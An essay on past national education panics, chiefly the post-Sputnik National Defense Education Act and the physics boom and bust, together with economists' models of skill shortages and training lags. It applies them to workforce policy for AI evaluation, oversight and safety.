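# What past national education panics predict about AI-era workforce and skills policy

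## What is an education panic, and what does it mean to be short of a skill?

An education panic is a period in which public alarm about falling behind drives a government to quickly expand training in particular skills. The alarm is usually about a rival country or a new technology. The best-known example is the American reaction to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. American officials and business leaders have warned several times since then of having too few scientists and engineers, and in the 2010s many governments promoted computer programming courses on similar grounds. Governments now make a similar case for skills in artificial intelligence (AI). Each time, someone has to estimate years ahead how many people with a given skill a country will need, and governments spend public money based on that estimate.

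Much of what people know about the American episodes comes from *Falling Behind?* (2014), a book by Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer at Harvard Law School. Teitelbaum describes a cycle of alarm, boom and bust. Somebody warns that the country has, or will soon have, too few scientists and engineers. The government responds with money, and the number of people entering the field grows fast. Then circumstances change, and the newcomers meet what Teitelbaum calls, in a passage that Inside Higher Ed quotes, "a bust in demand and chilly labor markets for new entrants". He counts five such cycles since the Second World War, each lasting ten to twenty years:

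- From 1948 to 1957, by the dates that Daniel Kuehn gives in his review, *Falling Behind?*, the United States trained physicists in large numbers for the early Cold War and its nuclear weapons, a boom that was already faltering when Sputnik went up.
- After Sputnik the federal government spent heavily on space, defence research and scientific training, until the money slowed in the late 1960s and thousands of scientists found that the jobs they had trained for no longer existed.
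- In the 1980s, as President Reagan built up the armed forces, a new alarm fed a boom in physics and some other fields, which collapsed in 1992 and 1993 when the Cold War had ended.
- Between 1995 and 2005 the internet and telecommunications industries boomed and crashed, and technology companies that had lobbied for more visas for skilled foreigners got them just as the bubble burst.
- Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and when the growth stopped there were too few grants and permanent posts for the people it had drawn in.

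During the Cold War the alarm came mainly from government and concerned the Soviet Union, as Yavor Ivanchev (2019) explains in *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply?*; afterwards it came mostly from companies, universities seeking research money and immigration campaigners. One alarm can also lead to another. Disappointed graduates put off equally talented younger students, according to Princeton University Press' summary of *Falling Behind?*, and the smaller classes that follow become evidence for the next alarm.

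Two of the five cycles fit the definition of an education panic only loosely. In the technology boom, companies mostly wanted visas. The NIH money paid for research, which also trained scientists because American university laboratories staff their projects with doctoral students and postdocs (researchers with doctorates on temporary contracts).

Teitelbaum's account is of limited use for forecasting because he collected cycles that ended in a bust. His cases show that the pattern recurs, but not how often an alarm turns out to be false. Margaret Harris (2014), in *Scientific booms and busts*, reports his own acknowledgment that overblown claims in the past do not prove present ones wrong. In Math Blog's review, *Falling Behind?*, a physicist thinks the harm to individual scientists is obvious but finds no convincing case that the country lost by it, since the same system produced the laser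 and the Moon landing. Some analysts reject Teitelbaum's premise, and a reply to him in Washington Monthly argues that the United States really does produce too few workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). This disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it is about what "shortage" means.

### Three meanings of "shortage"

The economists David Blank and George Stigler observed in *Demand and Supply* (1957) that people who complained of a shortage of engineers seldom defined "shortage," and distinguished three meanings of the word.

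One meaning of shortage is a shortfall against a social goal. Blank and Stigler's example is a country that sets out to have a tenth more engineers than a hostile power. Similarly, if the council of a town of 15,000 people wants one family doctor for every 1,500 residents and the town has eight, it is two short, even if no practice has a vacancy. This kind of shortage depends on the target, which is easy to dispute. In January 1918 the British press was worrying that only 833 medical students were preparing to qualify the next year, when 1,100 would have been normal. In *The Shortage of Doctors*, a letter from Guy's Hospital in London, Gerald Fitzgerald (1918) questioned that comparison because he thought the pre-war number had been far higher than needed. Blank and Stigler did not use this definition because nobody agreed on a goal and they could not construct one.

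Employers who say they are short of a skill usually mean that there are more jobs than qualified takers at the current wage. Suppose that schools in a district would hire 100 mathematics teachers at $50,000 a year, but only 80 qualified people want the work at that salary. The district is 20 teachers short. If it raised the salary to $56,000, it might want 92 teachers and find 92 willing, which would end the shortage without any new teachers being trained. Pay tends to adjust this way in a free market. The shortage persists where something holds pay down, as wage controls did during the Second World War and as fixed salary scales can in schools. Schools then face pressure to lower their hiring standards, which *A model for understanding teachers' intentions to remain in STEM education* identifies as the particular danger of a teacher shortage.

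Blank and Stigler thought the most natural meaning of a shortage in a free labour market was that the supply of workers grows more slowly than demand at recent salaries, so pay rises. When a building boom doubles the work for electricians, for example, their rates go up and householders start giving the simpler jobs to a handyman. This kind of shortage can occur even when every post is filled. In a shortage of engineers, Blank and Stigler expected some tasks to pass to people with less training who cost less, and they saw nothing necessarily objectionable in that. A great advantage of this definition is that an outsider can check for a shortage by comparing pay growth in the occupation with pay growth elsewhere. Blank and Stigler did this for American engineers and found no substantial shortage.

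In the debate over Teitelbaum's book, as Inside Higher Ed reported it, the participants used different ones of these meanings. Robert Atkinson, who ran a think tank with much of its funding from the computer industry, meant a shortfall against a goal. He argued that the country needed more STEM graduates to win a global contest for innovative industries. Anthony Carnevale of Georgetown University pointed to vacancies. STEM jobs were 11 per cent of jobs for people with bachelor's degrees but 28 per cent of online advertisements, and the advertisements stayed up longer. Hal Salzman of Rutgers University looked at pay. He argued that wages in information technology had not risen as they would in a real shortage, whereas in petroleum engineering they had risen and students had followed. He also offered another explanation for the slow advertisements, that employers under no pressure can wait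 for an exceptional candidate.

Carnevale also pointed out that STEM graduates earn more than graduates in other subjects. This is true, but economists identify a shortage by the relative growth of pay, not its level. Atkinson's objection to the pay test is harder to dismiss. If companies can hire in Estonia or bring engineers in on visas, American wages may stay flat even when American supply falls short of American demand. The test works for the market in which employers recruit, which may extend beyond the United States. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, who holds that any real shortage of scientists will show up in their pay, concludes instead that it makes little sense to ask about an American shortage at all.

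A minister and an employer can both be right that there is a shortage but need different remedies. The minister may want more physicists than companies and universities have money to employ. Training them meets the goal, but unless somebody also pays for more posts, the new physicists will compete for the existing ones, and pay and prospects will fall, which is the bust. The employer may be able to fill the job by offering a higher salary, but a larger supply of graduates is cheaper, and Teitelbaum suspects that this explains much of the lobbying. Employers also sometimes want people whom no course could produce. Math Blog gives a composite advertisement for a phone-game programmer with three to five years of paid industry experience in each of nine tools.

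The pay test is limited too. It counts only work that somebody is willing to pay for, so it often misses work that mainly protects the public. Blank and Stigler were careful to say that their finding had no bearing on shortages by standards other than the market's, which might be very important.

### The training lag

The training lag is the time between when a student chooses a field and when they can do the work. It varies widely by route. A bootcamp, a short and usually private course that prepares adults for a programming job, takes about three months full-time and six months or more part-time. A bachelor's degree takes four years in the United States and three in England. An American doctorate typically adds five to seven years, and in many sciences a postdoc of two or three years follows. Someone who responded to an alarm in January 2027 could finish a bootcamp that spring. A school-leaver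 who began a four-year degree that autumn would graduate in 2031 and complete a doctorate around 2037.

The size of a graduating class therefore reflects what students expected when they enrolled, which Blank and Stigler put at three or four years earlier. Teitelbaum warned in a Los Angeles Times article, *Is the U.S. losing the tech race?*, that conditions can change a great deal within the length of a single degree. The politicians who raise the alarm also need time to pass a budget and open courses, which adds to the delay.

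Employers rarely wait for new graduates to fill a shortage. The NIH budget rose from $13.7 billion in 1998 to almost $28.1 billion in 2004, and laboratories wanted researchers at once. Since a new American PhD cannot be trained in a year or two, much of the increase in postdocs consisted of people who had trained abroad, according to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, an article on the market for biomedical scientists. Permanent university posts did not grow to match. Engineering firms in the 1950s promoted people without degrees, and they could also use their existing engineers better. The second method was more promising because new entrants made up less than 5 per cent of all engineers each year, so a 1 per cent gain in the output of those already at work was worth more than a fifth of a year's new engineers. By the time a large new class graduates, employers may have found other ways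 to meet the need that justified it.

### The AI work in question

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how it fails. An evaluator might give a model a series of exercises in breaking into computers, check that the answers were not in its training data, and judge whether a model that succeeds in the exercises could also break into a real network. Evaluators work at AI companies, at government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and at non-profits such as METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can finish on their own.

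Human oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping AI systems in use. Most people who do this do it as part of another job, such as a radiologist who reads a scan that a program has already marked, or a benefits officer who can overturn an automated refusal. Above all, they need to know that job, since a radiologist catches the program's mistakes by reading the scan. The training lag for oversight is therefore often the same as for the underlying profession, which for a radiologist is more than ten years.

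AI safety expertise is the research and engineering skill needed to make AI systems behave as intended and to limit serious harm from them. Some researchers look for training methods that do not teach a model to deceive its users, and others study a model's internal computations to find out why it gave a particular answer. They work mainly at AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes. The same person often does both evaluation and safety research. People enter the field through doctorates, software jobs and short fellowships, so no single training lag applies.

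### How many people, and which skills

A government that pays for training can overestimate or underestimate how many people it will need. In 1949 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a manpower forecast, an official projection of how many people with a given qualification a country will need. The bureau projected that the US would have 450,000 engineers in 1960. Blank and Stigler found from the 1950 census that the country already had about 475,000, counted on a similar basis. The projection was too low partly because the bureau had greatly underestimated how many people became engineers without an engineering degree.

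A government can also misjudge which skills it will need, even if it gets the total right. Writing in the Los Angeles Times, Teitelbaum saw some evidence of too few people in petroleum engineering and social media. In the same years, only about one in five young biomedical PhDs was likely to get the permanent university post that most of them wanted. A campaign for more "STEM graduates" would have treated both groups alike. In *Falling Behind?*, Rush Holt (2015), a physicist and former congressman, lists as one of the subject's standing difficulties that little can be learned about individual specialities from the overall number of scientists.

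Training too many people in a useful skill leaves some qualified graduates without jobs because the posts are taken. When people are trained in the wrong skill, there are unemployed graduates and unfilled vacancies at the same time, and adding places on the same courses will increase the number of unemployed graduates without filling the vacancies.

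## What did the United States do after Sputnik, and what did it get?

The American government was already worrying about its supply of scientists when Sputnik went up in October 1957. In 1953 President Eisenhower set up a committee of officials to study how the country educated and used its scientists and engineers. It reported in April 1955, and on its advice he appointed a national committee, which first met in May 1956. Erwin Johanningmeier argues in *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* (2012) that the usual story, which begins with Sputnik and ends with the National Defense Education Act eleven months later, has overshadowed this work.

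The officials were concerned partly because Americans had few children in the 1930s, and this "lean generation" was now reaching working age. In a February 1957 paper for the national committee, E. D. Vinogradoff forecast that the number of men aged 25 to 34 in the labour force would fall by about 750,000 over the next decade, while the country would go on needing more scientists and engineers into the mid-1960s. The labour force forecast was fairly safe because these men were already alive, but the need for scientists and engineers depended on what the government and companies would choose to pay for.

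The committee's records also show that employers were turning away people who already had the skills. At the first meeting, the president of the US Chamber of Commerce said there were "trained women unable to secure a position". Arthur Flemming, who had chaired the earlier group of officials, agreed and said he had complained to engineering deans about how little they welcomed women. Women were earning only about a tenth of doctorates. It is hard to see why trained women could not find jobs if employers really had more openings than qualified applicants. At a later meeting, Aryness Joy Wickens, a senior official at the Department of Labor, told the committee that industry, government and colleges should hire more women. Hiring those who were already trained would have added skilled workers without waiting for them to train. One committee member had suggested that women could do more good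 as teachers than as engineers.

There was no sign of an emergency in engineers' pay either. In 1957, the year Sputnik flew, Blank and Stigler reported no substantial shortage of engineers.

### The count of Soviet graduates

The public alarm had more to do with the Soviet Union than with birth rates. Its main evidence was the claim that Soviet colleges graduated "two to three times" as many scientists and engineers each year as American ones. David Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, traces the claim to two Russian émigrés in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Nicholas DeWitt of Harvard wrote long studies of Soviet professional training, published in 1955 and 1961, and Alexander Korol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published one in 1957. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly funded the research centres where both men worked.

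Korol and DeWitt both warned readers against comparing the totals. Soviet and American degrees differed, and standards at some Soviet colleges were doubtful. The most serious problem was that the Soviet totals included large numbers of correspondence students, who mailed their homework to overworked instructors and never worked in a laboratory. Korol refused to print the two countries' enrolments side by side. DeWitt printed such tables, but only after explaining the problems at length, and added an appendix on the pitfalls of Soviet education statistics.

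Before Sputnik, other people were already repeating the ratio without the warnings. The *New York Times* put the Soviet lead on its front page in November 1954, working from a preview of DeWitt's first book, and the *Washington Post* ran a similar headline a year later. Officials from the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission used the ratio in speeches and in testimony to Congress, and newspapers reported what they said.

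Physicists used the launch to lobby for their field. I. I. Rabi, who knew Eisenhower from Columbia University, urged him on 15 October 1957 to use the satellite as a reason to train more scientists. Elmer Hutchisson, the director of the American Institute of Physics, told colleagues in December that they had an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence the public. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, repeated the ratio to journalists and on the radio, though his handwritten notes show that he did not know where it came from or how anyone had calculated it. Kaiser does not accuse these men of acting improperly, since lobbying for physics was part of their job.

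The ratio depended on which degrees one counted. According to Kaiser, DeWitt's data gave "two to three times" only when engineering, agriculture and health were added together and science and mathematics were left out. Replacing agriculture and health with science and mathematics shrinks the Soviet advantage by a factor of ten. If "advantage" means the excess over the American number, the lead falls from 100–200 per cent to 10–20 per cent. In physics, which most people in the debate considered the most important subject, the United States was graduating about twice as many students as the Soviet Union, and later estimates confirmed this. DeWitt's own tables contained the figures for all these comparisons.

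Even a correct count would have shown a shortage only relative to a social goal, here matching a rival. Blank and Stigler had used almost exactly this case as their example of that meaning of "shortage." The Soviet total could not show how many physicists American laboratories could employ.

### The National Defense Education Act

Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958. Kaiser puts its cost at about $1 billion, or nearly $8 billion in 2011 money. The House Committee on Education and Labor's report, *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), forecast a similar total, with $840 million over four years and another $230 million while the programmes wound down.

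Most of this money went to things other than training scientists, largely because many of the Act's supporters had wanted federal aid to education for years without getting it. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, later wrote that government leaders and educators had "seized upon the public response to Sputnik" to overcome the old resistance. The historian Barbara Clowse, whom Kaiser quotes, thought the bill's backers had been willing to stretch the evidence to pass it. Dana Ponte's *The First Line of Defense* (2016) traces the practice of funding education in the name of defence back to 1940. Washington did so again during the Second World War and the Korean War, and Ponte regards the Act as the end of that process.

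The sums below are the totals that the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* authorised for its first four fiscal years, 1959 to 1962. They are upper limits, and the U.S. Congress appropriated only $40 million to start the programme.

| Title | What it paid for | Authorised over four years |
|---|---|---|
| II | Loans to college students | $295 million |
| III | School equipment and state supervisors for science, mathematics and modern languages | $300 million |
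| IV | 5,500 graduate fellowships | No fixed sum; about $78 million if every fellow stayed three years |
| V | Testing and counselling in secondary schools | $88 million |
| VI | Foreign-language centres, stipends and teachers' institutes | Up to $61 million |

The remaining titles covered research on television and film in teaching, vocational education, a science information service and better state statistics.

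Under Title II, a student in need could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in all at 3 per cent interest, and had ten years to repay, starting a year after leaving college. The government cancelled a tenth of the loan for each year that the borrower taught in a public school, up to half. Colleges had to give special consideration to able students who wanted to teach and to those with ability in science, mathematics, engineering or a modern language, but students in any subject could borrow. The House committee had also wanted about 23,000 new scholarships a year, but the final Act did not include them. Kaiser's statement that the Act funded half a million undergraduate fellowships therefore most likely refers to the loans. At the average loan of $600 that the committee assumed, the federal money and the colleges' share would have paid for roughly 550,000 one-year loans.

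Title III of the National Defense Education Act paid half the cost of laboratory and language equipment for public schools, and states or districts paid the other half. Poorer states got more per child. Schools could not spend the money on textbooks, and Congress forbade federal officials to direct what any school taught. Title V paid for tests to find able pupils and for counsellors to steer them towards college. The House committee thought the country was losing talent because many thousands of able young people left high school early or never went to college.

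Under Title VI, the Commissioner of Education could pay for a language centre only after finding that government, business or education needed people who knew the language and that American colleges did not teach it adequately. The centre could also teach the region's history, politics and economics. Students received stipends only if they were likely to go on to teach the language in a college or do other public service.

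### How many scientists did the fellowships add?

Title IV of the Act bears most directly on the supply of scientists. Kaiser counts 7,000 new graduate fellowships under it in the first four years, or about 1,750 a year. Just before the Act, American universities were awarding only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. He concludes that the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences rose by 70 per cent overnight.

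This estimate is too high, partly because it is based on 7,000 fellowships. Congress authorised 1,000 in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three, a total of 5,500, or 1,375 a year. The same rates would give 7,000 over five years. With 5,500, the increase is 55 per cent.

The larger problem is that the 70 per cent holds only if every fellow studied engineering, mathematics or a physical science. Congress set no such condition, and a future history professor fitted the rules as well as a future physicist did. The Commissioner could approve only new or expanded graduate programmes, and only if they would train more college teachers and spread graduate education more widely across the country. Universities had to give preference to applicants who wanted to teach in higher education. The House committee said that college enrolments would double by 1970 and that colleges were already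 short of teachers. It wanted teachers who could prepare "future scientists, teachers, and leaders in many fields", and it did not want any one field to grow at another's expense.

The increase would be about 28 per cent if half the fellows were in Kaiser's fields, and about 14 per cent if a quarter were. Even these figures assume that every fellow finished a doctorate and would not have started one without the money.

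The Act was only one source of fellowships. In the spring of 1961 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, awarded nearly 3,600 fellowships in the sciences, according to Physics Today's *Fellowships* (1961). Most were for graduate study, and about 17 per cent, or some 600, were in physics. At most 4,000 of the Act's fellows could have been studying that autumn, across all subjects. The NSF chose its fellows directly, whereas the Act's fellowships went in blocks to universities, which picked the students, as the National Academies noted in a report on mathematics.

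### The physics boom and bust

The number of physics doctorates awarded each year had been growing fast since 1945. It doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, nearly twice as fast as in chemistry. At the pace of the 1930s, doubling would have taken eighteen years. Kaiser counts 52 American universities that awarded physics doctorates in 1950, 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970.

The annual number peaked in 1971 and was 47 per cent lower by 1980. Over the same period the total number of doctorates in all fields fell by only 8 per cent. Doctorates fell by 42 per cent in mathematics, 39 per cent in history, 31 per cent in chemistry and 30 per cent in engineering.

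Demand for physicists fell while many students were still in training. Through the 1950s and into the mid-1960s, more employers than applicants registered with the American Institute of Physics' placement service. By 1968 there were nearly four applicants for each advertised job, and in 1971 there were 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs. The 1971 figures come from the register at one American Physical Society meeting, so they are better evidence of how fast the market turned than of how many physicists were out of work. The change was especially hard on people in the middle of their studies, because a student who began a doctorate in 1965, when employers were still competing for physicists, and took six years to finish would have graduated in 1971. The National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) covers fellows up to 1973, so the fellowships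 also continued after the market had turned.

Kaiser compares all this to a speculative bubble. He takes the idea from the economist Robert Shiller, who defines a bubble as a period when investors' enthusiasm, more than any steady estimate of value, keeps prices high. In Kaiser's version, the hype began with the Soviet ratio, and Sputnik, the physicists and the newspapers amplified it. Congress then responded by funding training, which drew in more students and universities. Kaiser prefers this account to the economists' cobweb cycle, in which students choose a field by its current pay and graduate years later into a changed market.

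The bubble comparison fits the history of the ratio very well but the job market less well. For over a decade, employers had wanted more physicists than they could find. A housing bubble bursts when buyers stop believing in the prices, but physics jobs disappeared because the government, which paid for much of the work, cut its funding, not because people stopped believing DeWitt's tables. Kaiser lists the reasons for the cuts. Defense Department auditors began to doubt that basic research in universities had been worth the money, and student protesters were attacking the military's presence on campus. Relations with the Soviet Union improved, and in the early 1970s a stagnating economy brought further cuts to defence and education spending.

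### Defence money and the draft

The Act probably did not cause much of the boom, given the timing. The first fellows began their studies in 1959, and most could not have finished before about 1964. Between 1950 and 1963, the number of scientists and engineers with doctorates in the United States rose from 45,000 to 106,000, an increase of 136 per cent, while the labour force grew by 17 per cent. Almost all of these people had started their doctorates before the Act passed.

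The armed forces were the main funder of academic physics throughout. Kaiser's lecture slides *Cold War Classroom* (2020), which draw on the historian Paul Forman, put the military share of funding for academic physics research at 96 per cent in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. Military research contracts supported nearly all physics graduate students after the war. Other federal funding also rose quickly after Sputnik. Separately from the Act, the National Science Foundation raised its support for basic research from about $25 million in fiscal 1958 to almost $65 million in 1959.

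Students had another reason to stay at university, which pay figures do not capture. For about twenty years, the government let science students postpone military service. It began to withdraw these deferments in the late 1960s, as it sent more troops to Vietnam. In 1966, a young man who took a job instead of pursuing a doctorate could lose his protection from the draft.

Comparison with other countries gives a rough check on whether Sputnik mattered. Britain and Canada had worked with the United States on the atomic bomb, had similar doctorates and saw a similar rush into physics just after the war. But in the decade after Sputnik, the annual number of British physics doctorates doubled at the same rate as doctorates in all subjects, and in Canada physics grew nearly 20 per cent more slowly than the rest. Australian physics mostly kept pace with the population. Only the Soviet Union resembled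 the United States. The number of new Soviet physicists grew by 10.7 per cent a year between 1951 and 1974, more than one and a half times as fast as the number of all scientists. The total number of physicists and mathematicians grew at nearly the same pace in both countries.

The American boom therefore looks like a result of the arms race with the Soviet Union, not just of being a rich country with a growing university system. The comparison cannot separate the Act's effect from those of the defence contracts, the NSF money and the deferments, because the United States had all of them at once and Britain had none on that scale. Defence spending is a more likely cause than the Act, because the Soviet boom happened without the Act and the American one began thirteen years before it. *The Sputnik fable* (Physics Today, 2008) points to a related warning by David Goldston that scientists who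 oversimplify what the space race did for research funding may draw the wrong lessons from it.

Defence money paid for the physicists' training and for many of the jobs they trained for. This worked well while budgets grew, because the numbers of new doctorates and new posts rose together. When the government cut its spending, the number of posts fell at once, but students already in training continued to graduate for years.

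History doctorates went through the same cycle, although hardly anybody in the 1950s thought the Cold War required more historians. Their number grew rapidly in the 1960s, peaked in the early 1970s and then fell. One meeting of the American Historical Association around 1971 had 2,481 applicants for 188 positions. Kaiser attributes the growth to the general expansion of universities, which the alarm about scientists had helped to fund. Fellowships for future college teachers may also have contributed.

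### Did undergraduates turn to science?

The boom in doctorates after Sputnik can be consistent with the claim, sometimes made, that undergraduate science enrolment stayed flat, if that claim is about the share of students who chose science. The proportion of Americans aged 20 to 24 who earned a bachelor's degree doubled between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, so science could have kept the same share of students and still produced twice as many graduates relative to the size of that age group.

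The boom in physics doctorates could have happened without any growth in the number of undergraduates. According to Kaiser, American universities awarded 124,000 bachelor's degrees and 24,000 doctorates in physics from 1945 to 1975, or about one doctorate for every five bachelor's degrees. A department that raised the share of its graduates who stayed on for a doctorate from one in five to two in five would double its doctorates without recruiting more undergraduates. Research contracts and fellowships paid people to stay on. But the Act's money for undergraduates came mostly as loans, which a student could spend on a degree in English.

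### Loans and languages

The loans are the best evidence that the Act did some good, whether or not the alarm was correct. The House committee had found that 883 of the 1,746 colleges in a government survey had no loan funds, and that these colleges taught about 30 per cent of the country's full-time students. The Act gave colleges a reason to set up a loan fund, because the government contributed nine dollars for every dollar of their own.

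In 2005 the White House asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the government, what the Act had done for American science and technology, and especially for the supply of teachers. *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Flattau, Bracken and colleagues, 2005) examined the Act's titles on loans, school equipment, fellowships and counselling. It concluded that they had contributed to general upward trends while they were in force and had enabled students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college. The second finding is more informative, because college attendance was already rising for several other reasons, including the baby boom, which drove first-year enrolments up by 37 per cent in 1964 alone. The upward trends are therefore weak evidence of what the Act added. Loans, however, have an obvious way of helping students with less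 money, and they do so whichever subject turns out to be in demand.

Flattau and colleagues did not study Title VI, the language programme, though it may be the part of the Act that has lasted best. Ponte calls the language and area centres one of the Act's "most persistent and successful features". She is not neutral, since a successor to the programme paid for her own studies, and the programme's survival does not prove that its graduates were useful. Still, she was able to study Uzbek during the American war in Afghanistan, when the government classified the language as critical to national security. Nobody in 1958 could have forecast how many Uzbek speakers the country would want half a century later. But the government had paid for decades to keep small programmes in such languages going, so a student who wanted to learn Uzbek could find somewhere to do it.

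## Why do training booms end with too many graduates?

Employers in the 1950s complained that they could not find enough engineers, yet engineers' pay had been falling behind other people's for more than a decade. Economists trying to explain this worked out how a real shortage can turn into a surplus, even when employers and students respond sensibly to what they see.

### What engineers earned, 1929 to 1956

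Blank and Stigler divided the median engineering salary by the average earnings of all full-time employees and set the 1929 ratio at 100. The index was 106 in 1939, 81 in 1946 and 68 in 1954. Engineers' salaries rose in dollars after 1939, but other people's pay rose much faster. If employers had been competing for too few engineers, the index should have risen.

Census figures show a similar pattern. Between 1939 and 1949, the pay of men in the three main branches of engineering rose by 57 to 65 per cent, while chemists' pay rose by 81 per cent and pharmacists' by 120 per cent. Of the six other professions that Blank and Stigler checked, only college teachers had smaller pay rises than all three branches of engineering.

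Some of this fall had little to do with engineering itself. After 1929, earnings in every profession except medicine fell relative to those of the general workforce, which Blank and Stigler attribute mainly to the growing number of trained people. Engineers' share of the labour force doubled about every twenty years, from 0.12 per cent in 1890 to 0.94 per cent in 1950. An engineering degree still earned back more than it cost, so students kept enrolling.

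The job market for new engineers improved briefly after the Korean War began in 1950. Their starting salaries rose by 13 per cent between 1951 and 1952, as federal spending on military research grew, and Blank and Stigler accepted that supply had not quite kept up with demand. But from 1950 to 1956 starting pay rose by 51.5 per cent in engineering, only slightly more than the 47.9 per cent in accounting and 49.4 per cent across all fields. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, cites a 1961 article by the economist W. Lee Hansen, according to which new engineers' relative pay began to improve in 1953. The pay evidence against a shortage is therefore stronger for the 1940s than for the years just before Sputnik.

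### Why posts stay empty while pay rises

Blank and Stigler expected pay to adjust until every post was filled, but if demand keeps growing, pay may never catch up. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in what sense a shortage could exist in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, Arrow and Capron (1959) gave the name "dynamic shortage" to unfilled posts that persist because demand keeps rising while pay adjusts slowly.

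Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics, which is simplest for a single occupation. Suppose that the market starts in balance. Let X be the number of unfilled posts and p the rise in annual pay since the start, in thousands of dollars. Growing demand adds g posts a year. Each extra thousand dollars of pay draws *a* more people into the occupation and leads employers to give up *b* posts, so it removes a + b vacancies. After t years the number of unfilled posts is

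X = gt − (a + b)p

Employers raise pay faster when they have more posts to fill. Pay rises by kX thousand dollars a year, where k measures how quickly employers react. The number of unfilled posts then changes each year by

g − k(a + b)X

At the beginning X is close to zero, so vacancies pile up. As they accumulate, pay rises faster and removes more of them. The number stops growing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

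X = g / (k(a + b))

Pay is then rising by kX a year, which equals g/(a + b). The speed of reaction, k, has dropped out.

Suppose demand grows by 300 posts a year, a + b is 60 posts per thousand dollars, and k is 0.005, so each unfilled post adds $5 to the annual pay rise. Unfilled posts settle at 300/(0.005 × 60), or 1,000, and pay rises by $5,000 a year, just enough to offset the 300 new posts. If employers react twice as fast, only 500 posts stay unfilled, but pay still rises by $5,000 a year. At the original speed, employers could fill all 1,000 posts immediately by paying about $16,700 more. Pay takes three years and four months to rise that much, and by then the pay needed to fill every post has risen by another $16,700.

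Employers in this market are right to complain, because there are always jobs they cannot fill at the going rate. But the model also predicts that pay will rise during such a shortage, so it cannot explain a shortage of engineers between 1939 and 1950, when their relative pay was falling. It fits the early 1950s better. Arrow also showed that when occupations compete for the same people, pay usually ends up rising in all of them, even where demand has not grown. This might explain part of the rise in other graduates' pay after 1950, although some of them, such as accountants, are poor substitutes for engineers.

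A long shortage would still be possible if k were very small. If k is 0.0005 in the example above, then after five years there are about 1,400 unfilled posts and pay is rising by only about $700 a year, so someone looking only at pay could easily miss the shortage. Blank and Stigler looked for reasons why engineers' pay might respond this slowly and found little. The largest private employer had only about 2 per cent of the country's engineers, so no company could set the going rate. Engineers were also mobile. Of those who stayed civilians between 1939 and 1946, a quarter changed industry at least once and 30 per cent changed state. The Air Force could review salaries at its contractors, but Blank and Stigler found no sign that it used this power vigorously. A small k is more plausible today where public institutes with fixed salary scales compete with AI companies for safety researchers.

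In the model, a count of vacancies is also a poor guide to how many people to train, because the 1,000 unfilled posts exist only because demand keeps growing. If demand stops growing, pay keeps rising for a while and the vacancies halve about every 2.3 years, even with no extra graduates. If a government responds to the vacancies by funding 1,000 additional places on a four-year course, and demand stops growing a year later, only about 400 of the posts will still be open when the students graduate.

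### The cobweb cycle

In Arrow's model, people respond to higher pay immediately. Some can, such as a technician whom a firm promotes to an engineering job, but a school-leaver has to train first. The economist Richard Freeman modelled the effects of this delay with a version of the cobweb cycle. Kaiser explained the physics boom as a bubble rather than a cobweb cycle.

In the simplest form of the model, *a* and *b* are the separate slopes of supply and demand. There is some long-run level of pay at which the number of graduates matches the number of posts. For every thousand dollars that pay is above this level, *a* extra students choose the subject. They all graduate together after the training lag, and employers will take *b* extra graduates for every thousand dollars that pay falls. If pay starts above the long-run level by some gap, the next class is too large by *a* times the gap. Pay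 must then drop below the long-run level by a/b times the gap before employers will hire everyone. In other words,

next gap = −(a/b) × this gap

Suppose that *a* is 40 and *b* is 50, so that a/b is 0.8, and that a sudden need for engineers has pushed pay $10,000 above its long-run level. An extra 400 students enrol. When they graduate four years later, employers will hire them all only if pay is $8,000 below the long-run level. This low pay deters 320 students, and the small class that follows pushes pay $6,400 above the long-run level. The next class is too large again, and pay drops to about $5,100 below. On a graph of pay against graduate numbers, the path winds around the balancing point like a cobweb. If *a* were larger than *b*, the swings would grow instead of fading.

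The students in the first large class were right that engineers were well paid, but they did not allow for everybody else seeing this too. A training programme makes the first swing worse if it starts when pay is high. If the government pays for another 200 places in the same year, the class is 600 too large and pay falls $12,000 below its long-run level instead of $8,000.

This version is too simple because it treats each graduating class as the whole market. New engineers join a much larger existing workforce, so one big class changes starting pay much more than it changes pay across the profession. Kuehn and Salzman argue that engineering is still prone to these cycles because its curriculum is long and highly prescribed, and because firms cannot easily find substitutes for engineering skills.

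### Freeman's tests

Freeman tested the idea on American engineers in a 1971 book and again, with data up to 1972, in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). He also studied physics in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975). In his equations for engineering, starting pay rises with research and development spending and durable goods output, and falls when many engineers have just graduated. The number of first-year engineering students rises with starting pay and falls when other professions pay better. A large graduating class therefore lowers starting pay, which makes the next entering class smaller, as in a cobweb model.

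Syverson checked and extended Freeman's work in 1988. For 1948 to 1967, he found a looser fit than Freeman had reported and few significant results, which he blamed on poor data from just after the war. For 1948 to 1972, his results were almost the same as Freeman's. He then fitted the equations to the years up to 1984 and used them to forecast the next two. The forecasts were 103,059 first-year students for 1985, when there were 103,225, and 96,067 for 1986, when there were 99,238.

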